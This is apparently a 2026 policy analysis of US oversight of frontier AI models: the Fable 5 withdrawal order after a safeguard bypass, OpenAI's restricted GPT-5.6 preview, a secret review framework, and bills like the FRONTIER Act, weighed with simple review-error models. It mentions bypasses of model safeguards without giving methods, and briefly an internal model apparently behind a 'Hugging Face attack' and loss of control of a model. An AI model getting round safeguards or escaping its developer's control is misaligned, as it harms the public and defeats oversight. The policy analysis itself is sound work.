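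Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. The company says that in more than 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon reported, and that blocked requests go to an older model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that description includes the old safeguards, as the wording suggests, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's claim that a risk evaluation led to the order. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were very good but the remaining danger was still too high. The public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

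Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreigners, who got the model back along with everyone else. The repair changed what Fable 5 would do but not who could use it. This suggests that officials were worried about the safeguards all along and wrote the order about nationality because export law deals with foreigners.

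Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The proposed rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could learn of it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first factor. The government might have disagreed with that score, but with a shared scale both sides would have known which point was in dispute.

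### Was the order a good decision?

The order had some good results. Within 18 days Anthropic had fixed most of a known weakness, and a government office had tested the fix. By contrast, OpenAI judged its own fixes before it resumed training in October.

Withdrawing a model can also make sense before anyone knows how bad a flaw is. Suppose officials think a bypass has a 10% chance of enabling new kinds of attack that would cause $100 million of damage a day. The expected damage is $10 million a day, so if withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $6 million a day, officials should withdraw it while testers investigate.

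An order that was right when issued can become wrong within days. Suppose that after three days the testers put the chance at 2%. The expected damage falls to $2 million a day, and the model should go back on sale immediately. Keeping it off the market for another 15 days costs $60 million, far more than the $12 million gained in the first three days.

This calculation should count only damage that the withdrawal prevents. If attackers could switch to another model, keeping this one available would not have added a 10% chance of new attacks. Anthropic raised this point on the first day, and its technical staff were meeting officials almost daily by June 15, so the government could have checked it early. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 18 days were useful without knowing when CAISI reached its conclusions.

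The order was also poorly targeted. Its terms allowed a criminal in Ohio to use Fable 5, but not a hospital in Toronto or some of Anthropic's own engineers. In practice everyone lost access, including people who were using the models to find and repair weaknesses. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software also had to find every tool that might still be sending it requests, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised.

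A better order might have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until testers had approved a fix. This would have blocked a lot of legitimate security work, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for everything else. A law built around export licenses is poorly suited to an order like that.

The government's motives are open to question because of its earlier dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, according to Fortune (2026). The withdrawal order came three months later from another part of the same administration, which could have used it to punish the company.

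The evidence is mixed on whether the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic or concern about hacking. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, so the officials were probably worried about hacking in general. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and other models that could apparently find the same flaws stayed on sale. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which could explain the harsher treatment without any grudge. As with Nixon's contacts with the Federal Reserve, outsiders can't easily distinguish improper pressure from honest concern, and detailed reasons for the order would have helped.

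We also can't know whether Anthropic would have fixed the weakness anyway. It routinely deals with new bypasses and might have closed this one within days. But Anthropic considered the behavior harmless and knew that a stricter filter would annoy programmers, so it might have left the safeguards alone. In that case the order caused the repair, but the repair was worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than the extra false alarms caused.

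On the public evidence, the order looks more like a false block than a justified correction. I would have only moderate confidence in that judgment if it rested on Anthropic's account alone, but the experts' open letter and the later treatment of Mythos 5 also support it. Officials may have had classified evidence that would change that conclusion.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company objected to making such a process the "long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders.

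According to The Information, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), Sam Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. TechSpot adds that the criteria for approval were unclear. A company that wasn't approved could fall behind a competitor that was, without learning why.

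Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government forced a rival's model off the market, and could easily guess what might happen if it refused.

The request did less damage than the order because nobody was relying on GPT-5.6 yet, some customers could use it immediately, and the general launch followed in July. OpenAI also planned to use the preview to learn where its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Ball fears that a long delay would prevent this kind of learning.

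The delay's effect on safety is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest GPT-5.6 model found weaknesses in two web browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself, so the company rated it below "Critical". Officials evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's safety framework required. They may have been right, since a developer has reasons to set its threshold too high, but they didn't publish a threshold of their own.

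### A review process that few people can read

Before June, federal review of new models consisted mainly of CAISI's voluntary tests, which focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The executive order of June 2 gave intelligence officials a larger role. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Under the signed version, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers that submit those models for early review can work with the government to choose the first customers.

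The White House order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section that sets up these reviews, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from requiring Anthropic to get a license ten days later under another law. In July, Kessler told legislators that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's process. Developers therefore have a strong reason to join the voluntary program, even if no law requires them to.

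They had to wait to find out what joining involved. The review process and the definition of a frontier model were still uncertain in late July (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). An official said on August 3 that the framework was final (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House still hadn't published it five weeks later.

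The large developers had seen the framework by then. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small company that can't read the rules can't plan a release around them, so secrecy protects incumbents even if the rules are fair.

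Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the framework in mid-October as in effect a licensing system. The framework was still unpublished, and he listed basic open questions, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

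Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed hacking tests might help attackers. But officials could still publish the deadlines, the name of the office that decides and the way to challenge a decision.

The White House accord has since added internal controls and outside auditors, but none of its four layers defines when officials may hold back a model. The Commerce Department also hasn't renounced the power it claimed in June. Mayer Brown suggests the department could at least publish the technical features that would make a model subject to export controls. Developers would then know before launch whether they needed a license, instead of finding out three days later.

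## Would mandatory review before release stop bad decisions?

No federal statute specifies when officials may stop the release of an AI model, so the Commerce Department used an export law when it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. Several bills in Congress would change that, and one would have the government examine the most powerful models before customers could use them. A second check can catch a developer's mistakes, but it can also block good releases or lead the developer to check less carefully.

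### What a second veto does

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if people at every level approve it. In what they called a polyarchy, any member can approve a project alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. A law that requires an official's approval for each release puts the developer and the official in a hierarchy.

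Suppose developers propose 100 releases, of which 10 are bad. The developers' own checks clear 20% of the bad releases and 90% of the good ones, so without outside review, 2 bad and 81 good releases go out. If an equally skilled reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the developers', then checks those releases, she clears 20% of the 2 bad ones and 90% of the 81 good ones. The table shows this result and two less encouraging ones.

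| Who decides | Bad releases that go out | Good releases that go out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 2 | 81 |
| Developer and an equally skilled, independent reviewer | 0.4 | 72.9 |
| Developer and a reviewer who only repeats its evidence | 2 | 81 |
| Less careful developer and a weak reviewer | 3 | 81 |

The independent reviewer prevents 1.6 false clearances and causes 8.1 false blocks. Review is therefore worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a good one.

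At the invented company from earlier, releasing a model with a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage costs $200 million on average but avoids a delay that would cost $100 million, so the mistake has a net cost of $100 million. Holding back a harmless model for a month also costs $100 million. The ratio of the two costs is therefore only one, and the extra reviewer would do more harm than good. If the possible damage were $10 billion, releasing the model would have a net cost of $900 million, nine times the cost of a false block, and the reviewer would be worth having.

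Review is also harder to justify when bad releases are rare. If only 1 release in 100 were bad, the reviewer would stop 0.16 bad releases and 8.9 good ones per 100 reviewed. For review to be worthwhile, a bad release would have to do about 56 times as much harm as a false block. A law that covered every minor chatbot update would probably not meet that threshold, but one limited to models that might help build weapons could.

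Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. In the example, a third equally skilled reviewer would stop another 0.3 bad releases and 7.3 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad release does at least about 23 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This comparison leaves out the reviewers' salaries and the time others spend waiting for them.

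In the third row of the table, the reviewer reads the developer's test report and reaches the same conclusion every time. If she knows only that 6 of 200 break-in attempts succeeded, she can't know that better tools would have raised that number. Her review then delays the release without making anyone safer.

In the last row, the reviewer clears 60% of the bad releases she sees, and developers have started to rely on her. They now approve every good release and half of the bad ones, so 5 bad releases reach her and 3 go out. If developers had stayed as careful as before, she would have let only 1.2 through. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts some of this drop in care. But a developer that expects a rejection to be slow and embarrassing might test more thoroughly instead. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

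Attackers can also choose among developers, which makes the industry as a whole resemble a polyarchy. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of mistakenly clearing its own. The chance that at least one model is released is 36%. Independent review with the same error rate reduces this to 8% if it covers both companies, but only to 23% if it covers one. In this example, a law that doesn't cover a serious competitor, such as a foreign one, would lose more than half of its benefit.

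### What reviewers would do under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill provides for a good deal of review, but it would not require anyone outside the company to approve an ordinary release.

Its audit duty applies to developers that in the past three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. California's $500 million revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that spends heavily but has few customers, while this test would cover it. Each year, the developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.

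Auditors could see unredacted records and talk to staff, although the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The developer could pay them, but the fee could not depend on the audit's result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would still choose its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

The bill would make it harder than SB 53 does for developers to comply by writing a framework that commits them to little, because a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

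The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally. The organization would report its findings to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

However, "good enough" is oddly defined to mean that the safeguards ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $5 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster would pass, because its expected losses are $1 billion. It would pass even if the company had skipped a $50 million precaution that would halve the risk. A better test would be whether the company had skipped any precaution worth its cost.

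The company would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to respond to a report. The verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate, and Commerce would also receive that opinion. The bill lists fines for companies that deny access or don't respond, but not for companies that reject the verifier's advice. If a danger was serious but not imminent, officials might know about it but have no clear way to make the company fix it. Regulations under the act might close part of that gap.

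Verifiers would have some reason to speak up. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the risk of losing a license would matter much more than the risk of a lawsuit.

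Unlike SB 53, the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The bill counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

The law could weaken over time because officials could raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but couldn't lower them. If more efficient training allowed developers to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

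### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The possible harm has to be as large as in California's definition of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths.

A provisional order could take effect before the secretary had finished investigating. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to share the information he had relied on and show that it justified the order. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A longer order would require written findings, and the secretary would have to make new findings every 90 days to keep it in force.

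These rules would have answered several of the complaints Anthropic made in June. The company would have received the evidence, and the secretary could have restricted only cybersecurity requests instead of foreigners' access to the whole model. But Fable 5 might not have returned any sooner. Its suspension lasted 18 days, while the bill gives the secretary 30 days to decide after a company asks for a hearing. Until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If a month's delay costs $100 million, a mistaken order could cost $150 million before a judge considered it.

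The bill would also forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent another improvised use of export law, except perhaps when officials give a different reason. Lutnick's June letter was about foreign military intelligence, so a similar letter might still be lawful.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to halt a model. Independent evaluators would assess developers, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

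If the department and the judge must both agree to stop a release, it goes ahead if either would allow it, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy. Suppose each would independently stop 80% of bad releases and 10% of good ones. Of the 2 bad and 81 good releases that developers had cleared, 0.7 bad and 80.2 good would go out. Compared with the department acting alone, adding the judge lets through 7.3 more good releases and only 0.3 more bad ones.

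Few judges could evaluate an AI model as well as a specialist agency could. A judge who always deferred to the department would only cause delay, which matters if the catastrophe really is imminent. The court may be valuable mainly because officials have to show their evidence to someone who doesn't work for the president.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to test powerful models before they go on sale. He opposes relying on voluntary testing because responsible companies will cooperate but others may not. "There are bad actors out there," he said in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. He also thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

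Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models and information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with one possible 30-day extension.

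The NSA has classified tests and hacking expertise, so it could find things that a developer missed. In that respect it is much more like the independent reviewer in the table than the one who rereads the company's report.

A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before it could release the model. A mistaken recommendation does less harm than a mistaken ban, because the company can make the unnecessary repair and go ahead. But the company could still lose up to $200 million in sales during a 60-day review if the model would bring in $100 million a month.

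If the agency didn't finish in time, the company could release the model anyway, as under the proposal for CAISI described earlier. Suppose the NSA is as good as the independent reviewer but completes only half of its reviews, and developers that rely on it clear half of their bad releases. Of the 5 bad releases they clear, 2.5 go out unreviewed and another 0.5 get past the reviewers. That makes 3, again more than the 2 that careful developers would have released without review.

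Making companies wait until the agency finished would prevent those unreviewed releases, but an understaffed agency could then delay good models for months. Congress could reduce both problems by paying for enough testers. It could also let the agency extend the review deadline if it has found a specific danger, but not just because it is busy.

The review would apply again after a "substantial modification", so its effects would depend heavily on how regulators define that term. A company with four such updates a year could have a release under review for four to eight months of that year. If the term included new safeguards, the law could also delay safety fixes like Anthropic's June filter for Fable 5. Such fixes should reach users quickly, so regulators would need a faster route for them.

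Since the review comes before release, the bill seems to leave out models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The next table sets Gottheimer's bill beside the three parts of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | What the reviewer examines | Who pays | Can the reviewer stop a release? | What happens at the deadline | Does it cover internal use? |
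|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | The developer | No | The developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it | Yes, where the framework does |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Whether safeguards are good enough | Bill leaves this to regulations | No, but it must refer imminent dangers to the secretary within 72 hours | Releases don't wait for its reports | Yes |
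| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Evidence of imminent catastrophe | The government | Yes | A provisional order expires after 45 days at most | Yes |
| Gottheimer's bill | The model, its training, tests and release plans | Presumably the government | Generally, until the developer makes the recommended changes | The developer may release the model | Apparently not |

### State audits and federal preemption

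Illinois's SB 315 would require annual independent audits rather than review before release. The audits are the main feature that distinguishes the bill from the California and New York laws, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A model could be on sale for most of a year before auditors look at how the company handled it. An audit can't undo a bad release, but expecting one may influence the company's next release decision, just as it influenced the behavior of village officials in Java.

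Two California bills concerned the reviewers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This resembles Ball's proposal and shares its main weakness, which is that a careless developer could choose not to take part. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors but doesn't show which auditors can find a dangerous flaw.

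The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, but the bill introduced in July sets no end date for the block.

The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish a framework and arrange an audit. The first verifiers' assessments would come even later, because officials would first have to write the licensing rules. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, those assessments might not be due until 2029. Lawmakers could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal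 replacement began.

State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the disclosure or verification rules. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the ban covers what developers must disclose, not how they treat employees.

### Support, opposition and the new Congress

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into a statute. OpenAI supports the independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reports.

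Preemption has divided people who might otherwise agree. Technology companies want one national standard, and Democratic Representative Scott Peters praised the bill as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But when the June draft appeared, conservative Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

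*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Trahan's party took the lead after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her reworked version of the bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements would bring in reviewers earlier than a check on a finished model does.

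In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate plan to require developers to take reasonable precautions, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model, but they hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

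Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would go much further. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed to protect the public. In the earlier example, a complete pause would prevent 2 bad releases and 81 good ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a bad release did more than about 40 times as much harm as blocking a good one. People who think a bad release could kill everyone would say the real ratio is far higher.

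Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. It would not stop reviewers from wrongly clearing a system, but it might limit the resulting damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

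Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI companies. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A bill on audits and incident reporting has a better chance than one requiring the NSA's approval, because some large developers already support audits and Trump has repeatedly rejected compulsory licensing.

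Investigations don't need his signature. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would have to plant new forests to print all their subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

Those committees could collect the numbers needed for this kind of calculation. They could ask each developer how many releases its own testers opposed and how many of those went ahead anyway. They could also ask CAISI how often its voluntary tests found a serious problem that the company had missed, and how often the company then changed its plans. If CAISI rarely finds anything new, making its reviews mandatory would mostly add delay.
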